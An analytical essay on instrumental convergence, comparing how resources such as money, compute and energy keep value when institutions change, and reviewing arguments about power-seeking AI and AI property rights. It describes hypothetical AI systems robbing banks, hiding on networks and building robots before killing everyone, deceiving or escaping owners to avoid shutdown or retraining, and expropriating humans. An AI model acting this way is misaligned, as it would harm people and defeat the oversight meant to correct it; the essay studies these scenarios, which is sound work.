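# How well different resources keep their value when institutions change, and what this implies for power-seeking AI

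## Resources, institutions and how a resource can lose its value

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. For example, an agent that wants to cure malaria and an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi would both do better with more computers and more money. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that certain means raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list of such means includes resources, self-preservation and better technology. The thesis matters in AI safety because people can use it to predict some of what an AI system would do without knowing its final goals. The prediction is worrying because even a system that cared only about pi would have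 a reason to gather things that people need.

Bostrom's condition covers both goals and situations, and a resource can meet one half without meeting the other. Money serves nearly any goal in a society whose members accept it, but none on a desert island. Bostrom makes a similar point about knowledge: an agent with reliable expert advice at hand may have little use for knowledge of its own. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) applies the same condition to a longer list of resources, including money, computing power and energy. Carlsmith argues that if the structure of the environment makes control over such resources useful to an AI system's objectives, a sufficiently sophisticated planner will take that into account, and he adds that they are in fact useful for a great many objectives. One of his examples is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated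 players learned hide-and-seek. The players were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps in the arena and lock them in place. The blocks were worth having only because the rules of the game let players do this.

Money and computers are widely useful in a world with working banks, courts and suppliers. How much of its usefulness does each resource keep when these change, and how does that affect the argument that advanced AI systems would seek resources?

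### What an institution is

An institution is a set of rules and roles that people uphold together, such as a currency, a court, a property register or a market. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, the philosopher John Searle (2015) gives an influential account of how institutions work, comparing a knife with a twenty-dollar bill. The knife cuts because of its physical structure, whereas people can buy lunch with the bill only because they collectively accept it as money. Searle calls a job that an object can do only through such acceptance a "status function", and the rule behind it has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper with a certain printing (X) counts as a dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Property works the same way. A fence is a physical obstacle, but the land behind it belongs to someone only because other people treat it as theirs.

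Each institutional fact depends on others. Louis Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, points out that a dollar bill depends on the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the United States itself. Searle explains in *Human Social Reality and Language* that most money has no physical existence beyond a bank's record of it, held as magnetic traces on a disk. Institutional facts also require people to keep accepting them. Searle's example is the Russian Revolution, whose leaders wanted everyone to say "comrade" because the old forms of address helped to maintain the old ranks.

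Philosophers disagree about what holds an institution together. Searle's 2015 paper answers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who describe institutions partly as equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that each person keeps to because doing so benefits them as long as everyone else does the same. Searle thinks this misses the main thing, which is that a promise or a property right gives people a reason to act that does not depend on what they want or on what others are doing. He points out that most of the world respects property although many people would gain by ignoring it. The dispute matters for how institutions end. If the equilibrium view is right, a currency is in danger as soon as enough people expect others to refuse it, but if Searle is right, a sense of obligation might sustain the institution for a while after that. On both views, the holder of a banknote cannot keep it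 valuable alone.

### Seven resources and three dependences

A resource is anything an agent can hold or control that widens what it can do. Seven kinds cover most of what people have in mind when they discuss power-seeking AI:

- money, whether as coins, notes or bank deposits;
- legal claims, such as deeds, bonds, shares, patents and contracts;
- reputation, meaning what others believe about the holder's honesty and skill;
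- compute, the field's word for computing power and the chips that supply it;
- energy, including both stored fuel and a supply of electricity;
- physical infrastructure, such as factories, roads, cables and buildings;
- knowledge, including tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but have not written down.

Carlsmith's own list is close to this one, with skilled labour and social influence as separate items.

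These resources can lose their value in different ways because they depend on other people for different things. Some depend on acceptance, meaning that they work only if others will take or trust them. Money is the clearest example. *Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), an introduction from the Bank of England, describes modern money as an IOU that is special only because everyone trusts that everyone else will accept it. Reputation depends on acceptance even more, since it consists of other people's opinions.

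Other resources depend on enforcement because they work only if someone upholds the holder's claim. In *The Code of Capital*, the legal scholar Katharina Pistor distinguishes assets by what would remain of them without law. Land would still yield food and shelter, whereas financial instruments and intellectual property rights exist only in law. In Pistor's account, law ranks an asset holder's claim above competing claims (priority), extends that rank over time (durability) and across borders (universality), and lets holders turn private claims into state money on demand (convertibility). Pistor argues that most large fortunes would have been short-lived without this backing, which ultimately rests on a state's power to coerce. Enforcement therefore matters for land and factories too. Land would still grow wheat without courts, but its holder might lose it to someone else.

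Dependence on upkeep is the need for fuel, parts, repairs and skilled labour to keep arriving. It is easy to underrate, because a machine that works today looks self-sufficient. Writing for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, complain that planners often treat backup generators as perfectly reliable and worry only about fuel. They model a generator as having a constant failure rate, so that its chance of running for *t* hours without a breakdown is

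R(t) = e^(−t/m),

where *m* is the average running time before a failure. For well-maintained diesel generators *m* is about 1,100 hours. Over a two-week power cut (336 hours) the formula gives roughly 74%, and a small allowance for generators that fail to start brings the figure to the 73% that Marqusee and Stringer report. For a group of poorly maintained generators in Hong Kong, *m* was only 61 hours. A machine like that is more likely than not to have failed within two days. Both figures assume that the fuel never runs out.

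Most resources have more than one dependence, and the form in which someone holds a resource can matter as much as its kind:

| Resource | Acceptance | Enforcement | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Total | High for deposits, low for coins | Low for coins; deposits need the bank's staff and computers |
| Legal claims | Some, when the holder wants to sell | Total | Low: someone must keep the records |
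| Reputation | Total | Low | Low |
| Compute | Low if owned, high if rented | Title to the machines, or the rental contract | High: electricity, cooling, parts, technicians |
| Energy | Low | Title to the fuel, or the supply contract | High for a grid, lower for a full tank |
| Infrastructure | Low | Title and permits | High |
| Knowledge | Low to use it, higher to sell advice | High for patents, otherwise low | Low if written down; skills need practice and successors |

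The table covers what a resource needs to keep working, not what someone needs to acquire it. Buying a generator, for example, requires money that the seller will accept.

### Three kinds of institutional change

Institutional changes can reduce the value of a holder's resources in three ways. In a rule change, institutions keep working but alter what everyone's holdings are worth, as in a currency reform, a nationalisation or a new regime. In an exclusion, they keep working but stop serving one particular holder, as when a bank freezes an account. In a collapse, they stop working for everyone. The categories sometimes overlap (a law that nationalises a single firm is formally a rule change but has nearly the same effect as an exclusion), but each tests a different way in which a resource can depend on institutions.

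Exclusion is the least familiar of the three, and the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague are a current example. The United States sanctioned the French judge Nicolas Guillou in August 2025. *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare* (Corlin, 2026) reports that he can no longer use most credit cards, because Visa and Mastercard dominate the market, and that Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. Some banks go further than the sanctions require and reject any payment from a person on the list. *There Are No Bricks Here* (Amos, 2026) reports that the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost has lost all her credit cards, although Dutch and Canadian banks issued them. *ICC Judge Loses Access to Funds in UK Due to US Sanctions* (Novara Media, 2026) notes that the British government has publicly condemned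 the sanctions, but she still cannot reach money she holds in Britain. Cards and accounts in these countries work as before for everyone else.

The same thing can happen to an organisation. In October 2026 the United States placed sanctions on the court itself. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut it off from dollars, financial services and technology companies, and gave American businesses six months to end their ties with it. An organisation excluded in this way loses more than money, because if it runs on a supplier's software, it also loses the upkeep of that software.

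Retained value is what a holder can still achieve with a resource after an institutional change, as a share of what they could achieve with it before. A share of 1 means that nothing was lost. The share can rise above 1, since some things become more useful in a crisis, and it usually depends on how long after the change it is measured. Because retained value is relative, a large fortune that retains a tenth of its value may still be worth more than a small tool that retains all of it.

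### Four objects, three changes

Suppose a person has a bank deposit, a gold coin, a diesel generator with a full tank, and a bread recipe she knows by heart.

After the First World War, Germany went through a rule change that left it with banks and a currency but destroyed the value of the mark. According to McLeay and colleagues, something that cost one mark in 1918 cost more than 300 billion in 1923. Leaving interest aside, a deposit of a fixed number of marks kept less than one part in 300 billion of its buying power. In a change like this, the deposit does far worse than the gold coin, the generator or the recipe. A deposit is a debt that the bank owes, whereas gold is a claim on nobody, and no issuer can dilute it. The generator still runs as long as its owner can pay for diesel, and the recipe still makes bread.

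But the resources would rank differently under a different rule change. If the government kept prices steady and made everyone hand in their gold for a token payment, the coin would lose most of its value while the deposit kept its full value.

Exclusion changes the order again. The deposit may be intact on the bank's books, but it is worth close to nothing to its owner until the bank lets her spend it. The coin can change hands without a bank, so it keeps much of its value, though probably not all: a hotel chain will not take it, and a cautious dealer may check her name against a list of excluded people. The generator works until it needs a part, which may be hard to get. Guillou's experience suggests that even an online order from a European shop can fail if an American firm such as UPS makes the delivery. Only the recipe keeps its full value, at least while she bakes for herself and can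 get flour.

In a collapse the power grid fails along with the banks, and nobody will honour the deposit. The previously idle generator becomes the only source of light and refrigeration in the street. Its retained value is well above 1 for the first days, and in the first week it is the best of the four resources to have. By the third month it may be worth little more than the deposit, because its fuel would have run out long before then. Even with a steady supply of fuel, the same formula gives a well-maintained generator only about a 14% chance of running for three months without a breakdown, though this extrapolates far beyond the two weeks that Marqusee and Stringer's estimates cover. If it did break down, there might be nobody to repair it. It is hard to predict whether the coin would keep its value. People without working money tend to settle on a substitute, but it may not be gold.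 In some prisoner-of-war camps of the Second World War it was cigarettes, which even non-smokers accepted because they could trade them on. The recipe remains useful as long as there is flour, a fire and someone who remembers it.

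## The view that physical resources matter most under any institutions

The ranking of the deposit, the coin and the generator changed with each kind of institutional change. One school of thought in AI safety holds that such reversals matter little for predicting what a very capable AI system would seek, because pursuing any goal takes matter and energy, whatever the government or currency. On this view, the system would seek money only because people currently trade physical things for it.

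### From physics to money

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), four years before Bostrom's paper. He expects advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a short lecture on the same argument, lists these resources as space, time, matter and free energy. (Free energy is energy that can do work. A tank of diesel has far more of it than the same amount of heat spread through a cold lake.) Omohundro argues that having more of these resources helps a system achieve almost any goal, and that the system has no built-in reason to care who gets hurt while it collects them.

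None of the four depends on acceptance or enforcement. A litre of diesel releases the same heat whoever owns it and whichever party is in power. Any goal that involves doing something, even one that looks purely mental, requires a physical process, and every physical process takes room, time, material and energy. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a system with no interest in the physical world would have uses for matter and energy, such as building more computers and cooling the ones it has. Another page of the supplement, *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, adds that a system could acquire resources without being greedy in the way people are, because securing them is part of achieving nearly any goal.

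A later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), adds money as a resource. It imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would also benefit from money, which could buy chess books, lessons and more computing power. It therefore develops subgoals of acquiring both, which Omohundro expects to lead it to break into computers and rob banks.

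In this example, more computing power makes the robot play better whatever anyone else does, whereas money helps only if a bookshop, a tutor or a seller of computers will accept it. Advances in chess programs since the example was written also favour the physical view. No human tutor could teach a present-day program much, so some of the things the robot was going to buy would no longer help it, while extra computing power would still improve its play.

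Omohundro does give institutions a role. When someone else holds a resource, he expects a system to consider trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder as ways of getting it, and he recommends laws and enforcement for AI systems like those that restrain human sociopaths. A chess-playing robot that expects to get caught may find robbery a poor way to get resources. But on this account the robot wants computers whatever the law is, and the law affects only how it tries to get them.

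*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, finds good support in the paper for the claim that an AI system could end up with these drives. It finds that the stronger claim, that a system very likely would, needs further assumptions. One is that the system would still seek more resources after it had enough to do its job comfortably.

### Bostrom's case for a system without rivals

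Bostrom addresses that question by considering humans, who gather far more than they need to live on. He grants that much of this has social motives, since conspicuous wealth helps people gain status, mates, friends and influence. A superintelligent system without these social motives might therefore stop early, perhaps once it had enough computing power to run its own mind and some virtual reality.

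Bostrom rejects this conclusion. He notes that a resource's value depends on what its holder can do with it, which depends on technology. Uranium, for example, was useless to a medieval king. With mature technology, an agent could process matter, space and free energy to serve almost any goal. It could run its own mind faster or for longer, create new lives and civilisations (physical or simulated), or build backups and defences. These projects could easily consume more than a planet's worth of material, so a superintelligent system would not run out of uses for resources as a rich person might.

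He then argues that an advanced agent could get more resources with little effort. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from material it finds. Once an agent can make one, a single successful launch is enough to gradually colonise a large part of the universe, so even resources of slight value are worth having. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to compute better ways of running the planet and to fortify it. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that there really were 32, if it had nothing better to do and the checks didn't use up anything it cared about.

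The objection also fails if the agent is impatient. Suppose it values something *T* years away at only d^T times the value of the same thing today, where *d* is a number below 1. If a probe launched in year *T* will bring a benefit *B* and use resources worth *C*, the agent compares d^T × B with d^T × C. Discounting shrinks both by the same factor, so a launch that is worth making today is still worth making in a hundred million years.

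Bostrom draws this conclusion for a singleton, an agent that faces no serious rivals or opposition and can set global policy by itself. A singleton would have little need for money, since nobody could insist on being paid, and little to fear from a currency reform or a frozen account. His argument is therefore strong where institutions no longer constrain the agent, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that physical resources matter most under *any* institutions, including current ones.

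Bostrom acknowledges that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily, or to turn raw material into something useful, may often find that gathering more isn't worth the investment. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. A latecomer might find that its rivals had already taken everything within reach, and Bostrom thinks that strategic considerations between such agents complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands. Both conditions apply to today's AI systems. Bostrom also mentions filing a tax return as a convergent goal that exists only because of an institution. Filing spares people in modern societies trouble that would interfere with most of their other aims. If this counts as a convergent goal, a goal can be widely useful without being physical.

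### A model of taking and leaving alone

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave a mathematical version of Omohundro's argument. They wanted especially to answer people who expect a powerful AI system to ignore humanity because resources are plentiful elsewhere, or to trade with humanity because cooperation benefits the system.

Their model divides the universe into *n* regions, each of which is in some state. The agent holds a set of resources. At each step it shares out some of them among the regions and takes one action in each region, and what it can do there depends on the resources it has put in. An action may change the state of its region, and it gives back some set of resources, which can be larger or smaller than what went in. Anything the agent did not share out simply stays in its pool. The agent cares about the final state of the universe,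 which it scores by adding up a separate score for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent then carries out the complete plan with the highest total score. If a region's score is the same whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to that region.

The argument depends mainly on two definitions. A null action gives the agent no resources beyond those it put in. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that never loses any of the resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind projects such as building solar panels, which take energy to make and later return more. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with is a "free lunch".

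Lemma 1 concerns an agent that is leaving some region *i* alone. Let *b* be its plan, with only null actions in region *i*, and let *a* be a cheap lunch in that region that uses only resources *b* does not need elsewhere. Now let *c* be the plan that follows *a* in region *i* and *b* everywhere else. The lemma states that the agent can carry out *c*, and that if it is indifferent to region *i*,

U(c) = U(b).

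The null actions in *b* add nothing to the resource pool, and the cheap lunch never shrinks it, so at every step the agent has at least as much as it would have had under *b*. It can therefore still do everything it was going to do elsewhere. The other regions end up exactly as they would have, and the agent does not care what happens to region *i*.

This result is weak by itself, because an agent that loses nothing by taking resources also loses nothing by leaving them. A further theorem shows that if the new resources would let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them, every best plan involves taking something from region *i*. A last theorem extends this to an agent that does care about region *i*. The agent still takes resources from the region if the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ, the difference between its scores for the best and worst things that could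 happen in region *i*.

### A worked example

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, though some regions may count more than others.

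Take two regions of four cells each. The agent's workshop starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. The other region starts as 1100, which is how its human inhabitants like it, and each 1 there is worth *w*. The agent begins with no energy. If it leaves the humans alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own cells to change the other two, for a total score of 2 + 2w. But it can always do better than that:

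| Value of *w* | Human region ends as | Workshop ends as | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 11XX | 111X | 3 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 1111 | 1XXX | 1 + 4w |

An indifferent agent (w = 0) burns the whole human region and doubles its score from 2 to 4. An agent that cares a little (w = 0.4) also burns it, because sparing the two 1s would give it a score of only 3.8. An agent that cares a great deal sacrifices most of its own workshop to fill the human region with 1s, which the inhabitants did not want either. No value of *w* preserves the pattern 1100. The agent would keep the region as it was only if it valued that particular pattern, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely to happen by accident because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

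They use the same reasoning to answer the suggestion that a powerful system would leave people alone because space contains so much more energy than Earth. In the model, the agent has no reason to pass up one source just because others exist. It leaves a region alone only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. They doubt that this is true of Earth, where land receives around ten million joules of sunlight per square metre each day and has about ten times that amount stored in living matter.

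In the model, trade is one more way of getting resources, so the agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking. Suppose, in the example, that the inhabitants would give an indifferent agent two units of energy for a service that uses none of its resources. With two units it could get three 1s in its workshop, which is better than the two it gets alone but worse than the four it gets by burning their region. If the inhabitants could spoil three of their four cells before the agent reached them, an attack would yield only one unit of energy. The workshop would then end up with only two 1s, so the agent would trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that cooperation may well be the best policy for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity. They expect cooperation to end when the machine gains access to something more profitable.

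### Where the theorem is silent about money

The mathematics is sound, but it does not favour physical resources over institutional ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their notion of a resource is very general, and they use it to represent technology as well as energy and matter. It can represent money just as well. If each unit of energy in their example is a dollar and the human region is a town with a bank that the agent can rob, the agent takes four dollars and spends them on improving its workshop, and every step of the proof still holds. The theorem therefore supports the claim that agents will seek whatever opens up more actions in the world they are in, which in a market economy includes dollars. The reason for ranking energy above dollars has to come from Omohundro's point about physics.

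The model also leaves out the kinds of loss that would distinguish one resource from another. Resources that the agent sets aside stay in its pool unchanged, so each has a retained value of exactly 1. In the model, a banknote put away before a currency reform keeps its full value, and so does a generator that nobody has serviced for ten years. Mark Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, points out that the model's agent knows everything, is not itself made of resources, and owns things that never decay. He thinks each simplification is harmless alone, but that together they remove a serious risk. A real system consists of parts that break, and it may not know which people and machines keep it running, so it could destroy something it needs because it believes it can safely take it. Neyer concludes that the safest course for such a system might be to look after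 the agents around it. His criticism of the model seems right, but this conclusion is a large step, since the same uncertainty could equally make the system cautious about whom it relied on.

One could write a currency reform into the rules that govern a region, but the agent knows all the rules, so it would foresee the reform and spend its notes beforehand. Other people can likewise appear in a region only as part of how it works, behaving in ways the agent can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list this among the limits of their work. In the trading example, the inhabitants' ability to spoil three cells was fixed from the start. Real inhabitants who noticed the agent preparing an attack might freeze its accounts, cut off its electricity or form an alliance against it. For similar reasons, Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the theorem gives only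 limited support to Bostrom's thesis. A result that assumes separate regions and particular rules for how resources grow cannot show that something is useful across a "wide range of situations".

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a resource can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it by any means necessary. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the terms of the model, he has a large Δ. We can use the last theorem to predict what an agent will do once we know how its Δ compares with the gains from taking, but not to estimate how many AI systems would have a Δ smaller than those gains. The objection applies to energy and money alike, so it weakens the prediction of dangerous resource-seeking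 without changing the order of the resources.

The physical view has a gap that seems more important for the ranking. Omohundro's argument shows that an agent needs to *use* matter and energy, but not that it needs to control them. A company that rents its servers uses electricity and silicon without owning either. Where contracts are reliable, an AI system could pursue nearly any goal while owning only money, by paying to use the physical resources it needs. To show that it also needs control, holders of the view need a reason to think that renting will eventually be worse than owning.

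### Money as a temporary step

Proponents of this view argue that the institutions that let a system rent and buy resources also limit it. People can raise the price, refuse the sale or switch the machines off. A sufficiently capable system would therefore try to end its dependence on them, partly by using money.

Donald Hobson gives a short version of this reply in a comment on Neyer's essay. He imagines an AI system, not especially good at manipulating people, that hides on human networks and earns money by selling computer games. Posing as a chief executive who works remotely, it then sets up a small company that makes robots. Eventually it has robots somewhere out of the way that can build more robots without human help. The plan depends heavily on institutions at first, since it needs customers, a bank and presumably a company register, but the system eventually needs none of them, and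 in Hobson's story it then kills everyone. Hobson grants that relying on human-made chips is a weakness, but one the AI "will have at first but will quickly remedy". The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on the same essay, accepts that Neyer has a good argument against suddenly killing humans, but does not think it counts against gradually automating their work. He expects this automation to happen anyway as machines become cheaper, and it would also reduce people's say over the future.

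On this view, the evidence that money works well today is irrelevant. A system may pay its bills and respect property because that is its best available option. Bostrom warns against taking comfort from such behaviour, because an agent that wants digits of pi and cooperates to get more of them will stop cooperating when something else yields more.

The reply answers the charge that the physical view ignores institutions, but it also makes the view depend on a forecast. Money is a temporary step only if machines could eventually supply themselves with energy and parts, and only if the system expects to reach that point without losing too much and before anyone stops it. Neyer asks why a machine with a working global supply chain would risk its own destruction to replace it. Hobson answers that people are a danger to the system too, and that on a cosmic timescale it has time to build slowly.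 Which of them is right depends on the system's chances of success. Tarsney reaches a related conclusion from decision theory, finding that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power than about others. The case for physical control is strong for a system with such a chance, but a system that rated its chances as poor would have much less reason to treat money as temporary.

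## The view that an AI would preserve the institutions behind its assets

A system that expects to keep needing money has a reason to care what happens to banks and courts. Some writers on AI safety think a system that seeks resources would therefore want to preserve these institutions. If it owned bonds and shares, it would lose them if the courts stopped working, so it would have a reason to support the courts whatever it thought of the law. On this view, an asset's dependence on enforcement makes it less secure for its holder but protects everyone else, because it gives a powerful holder something to lose.

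The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He argued that people should worry less about whether future machines share their values than about whether both accept the same law. He compared this to choosing a country to retire to, where it matters more that the locals respect a pensioner's savings than that they share her opinions.

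Matthew Barnett makes the argument more concrete in *Consider granting AIs freedom* by imagining a system of roughly human ability that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. If its owners can shut it down or retrain it at will, it has good reason to deceive them or escape. If it can own property and make contracts, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly, while fraud or violence would risk imprisonment or deactivation, during which it would make no paperclips. Barnett accepts that property rights would not restrain a system that valued theft for its own sake, but he expects few systems to have such goals.

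### Property as a focal point

Barnett's paperclip-maker behaves well because people can still punish it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to explain why AIs would respect human property even after people could no longer punish them. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals of their own should have the right to earn wages and to own the same kinds of property as people, such as land and shares.

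Assadi treats property as a focal point in a coordination game, meaning an answer that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock, although any other spot would do. Property rights work similarly, since everyone knows roughly who owns what and benefits from respecting those claims as long as others do too. This is close to Hindriks and Guala's account of institutions as equilibria, and it suits machines better than Searle's does, because an AI would not need to feel any obligation. Assadi also doubts that property rests on human instinct. Hunter-gatherers have the same instincts as everyone else but little private property, and some bands ridiculed, shunned or even murdered skilled hunters who refused to share their kills.

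His main illustration is Alaska, whose private and state wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because they fear what would follow. People in every other state would wonder whether they might be next, and they would work and invest less, so there would be less for anyone to buy. He expects AIs to reason the same way about human property. If a group of them seized it, each would learn that ownership no longer protected anyone, including itself.

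The Alaska example is a thought experiment, which Assadi does not offer as evidence. It also has a simpler explanation. Dividing $1 trillion among some 340 million Americans would give each about $3,000, so even a slight fear of being the next to lose property would outweigh the gain. AIs would face a much greater temptation if they became able to seize human property while people still owned nearly everything.

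### What War Communism can show

Assadi cites Russia as historical evidence. Between 1918 and 1921, under War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' crops, banned private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan asked why property should be so stable. Assadi answered with figures for what followed: industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population.

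These figures are broadly in line with those of economic historians, although the first is too high for industry as a whole. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* puts the 1921 output of large-scale industry at 21% of its 1913 level, all industry at 31%, and agriculture at 60%. Comparisons with 1913 also include any damage from the First World War. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison reconstructed Russia's national income for 1913 to 1928 and found that the economy did somewhat better in that war than historians had thought, and correspondingly worse in the civil war that followed. The First World War therefore probably did not cause most of the collapse.

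The effects of the expropriations are much harder to separate from those of the civil war, because both happened in the same years. The recovery doesn't help separate them, since Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, just as the main fighting was ending. War Communism also combined several policies. A factory might have stopped because the state had seized it, because its workers had left to look for food, or because the front line had cut off its coal.

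Even if expropriation caused the whole collapse, the example would support only part of Assadi's argument. The Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it, and a peasant who expects to lose the harvest has little reason to sow. But Assadi wants to protect people in a future where they no longer produce anything and live off what they own. Taking their property would reduce output only if it deterred the AIs that did the work from producing.

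### Owners who produce nothing

Filan presses this point in the interview. Property rights are useful because they let productive agents coordinate and give them a reason to invest. If humans did nothing useful, AIs could adopt a rule allowing property to be taken only from owners who do no work. Working AIs would have no cause for alarm, since they could see that the rule didn't apply to them.

Assadi replies that the AIs that work now would not always have work. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, and the least capable kind earns wages today but will eventually be made obsolete by better machines. Those AIs will then be in the same position as the humans, with savings but no labor to sell. A rule that the useless may be robbed is bad for anyone who expects to become useless, just as it would be bad for a worker who plans to retire.

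Filan points out that this reply assumes AI will keep improving and old systems cannot simply be upgraded. There might eventually be a best possible kind of AI, which would never expect to become obsolete. Assadi answers that such systems would still employ or trade with lesser ones, which might strike or demand higher wages if they saw the humans lose everything. Filan then supposes that the best systems do 60% of the work and the lesser ones 40%. The best could destroy the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option human conquerors never had. Assadi thinks the lesser systems could wreck their data centres first. Both accept that this depends on how hard it would be to break computers in such a world, which nobody knows.

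Assadi's reply shows that AIs would lose something by robbing idle owners, but not that they would lose much. The loss would be large only if AIs saw the humans' fate as a precedent for their own. They might instead treat humans as a special case, since humans and machines are easy to tell apart and no machine will ever be classed as human.

Filan compares this to how people treat farm animals. A pig can presumably understand not wanting to be killed, and people who expect machines to surpass them have a reason to set a good example by sparing pigs. But Filan notes that even among people who work on AI risk, most are not vegetarian. Assadi answers that animals do not observe any norm against killing, so there is no reciprocity to preserve, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might later treat them. AIs would be aware of their successors from the start. That is a real difference,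 but people who study AI risk are also aware of their possible successors, and most of them still eat meat.

Filan also worries about stability. Even if no AI had a strong reason to start taking human property, each might have a 0.5% chance of doing so anyway. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 63%. If one succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

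### Other places to draw the line

Assadi grants that his argument fails if AIs would gain by moving to a different focal point, and he considers three.

In one of them, a single superintelligent system owns everything. If one system could kill everyone and then supply all its own needs, it would have no other agents to reassure, and Assadi agrees that it would have no practical reason not to steal. But he thinks this is unlikely, because it would require a feedback loop in which AI software improved itself very quickly. In the model he uses to discuss this loop, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates; if it is below 1, progress peters out. Assadi thinks *r* has recently had about an even chance of being above 1. But chips and data were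 also growing during that period, whereas in a software explosion the stock of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to generate all their own data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%.

He also expects AIs to keep excelling at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy. They would therefore need to work with people for a long time and would acquire property alongside them. Some of his examples from January 2026 are already out of date. He wrote that AIs could not replace even junior programmers, but agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His argument holds only if the period of mixed abilities lasts long enough for AIs to become established as owners, and rapid progress shortens that period.

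Second, AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer need property to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational agents have trouble making deals when they have private information or cannot bind their future selves. Some writers expect AIs to solve this by showing each other their code, but a neural network's code does not reveal what it will do. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, though either might hide a back door in it.

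He adds that a large gap in ability to coordinate does not usually lead to theft. Amazon uses legal and technical arrangements that a beach ice-cream seller could not follow, but it does not take his cart. Borrowing an example from the researcher Katja Grace, Assadi argues that people do not trade with ants because the two cannot communicate. People would gladly pay ants to clean the inside of pipes if ants could understand the offer. Filan suspects that humans might be in the ants' position, unable to understand whatever advanced AIs use in place of contracts. Assadi replies that humans could still take part in the simpler kinds of trade they do understand, as the ice-cream seller does, provided that both sides began under the same property system. This condition matters to him because the clearest case he knows of profitable total expropriation, the British colonisation of Tasmania, involved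 two peoples with no shared law.

The third alternative is that only AIs can own property. Assadi questions why the world should divide between humans and AIs when there could be many mixed groups with rival interests. He thinks that denying AIs any rights would make that division more salient, as slavery did with the division between slaves and free people. His point about mixed groups is weaker once people have nothing left to contribute to them, because an AI would then lose very little by abandoning its human partners.

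Assadi told Filan that he would put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Much of the remaining risk comes from scenarios with a single dominant AI, where property rights cannot help.

### How trade changes the decision to attack

Assadi's argument needs AIs that fear one another. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein offer a reason for peace that would work even if all AIs acted as one. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humans and AIs as two players in a game. They suspect that this may not even be a simplification, because millions of copies of one system with identical goals might behave as a single agent. (If so, Assadi has a problem, since such copies would have no need of property among themselves.)

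Under present law, AI systems own nothing and are themselves property. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has good reason to resist. In the model, each side can either attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own goals:

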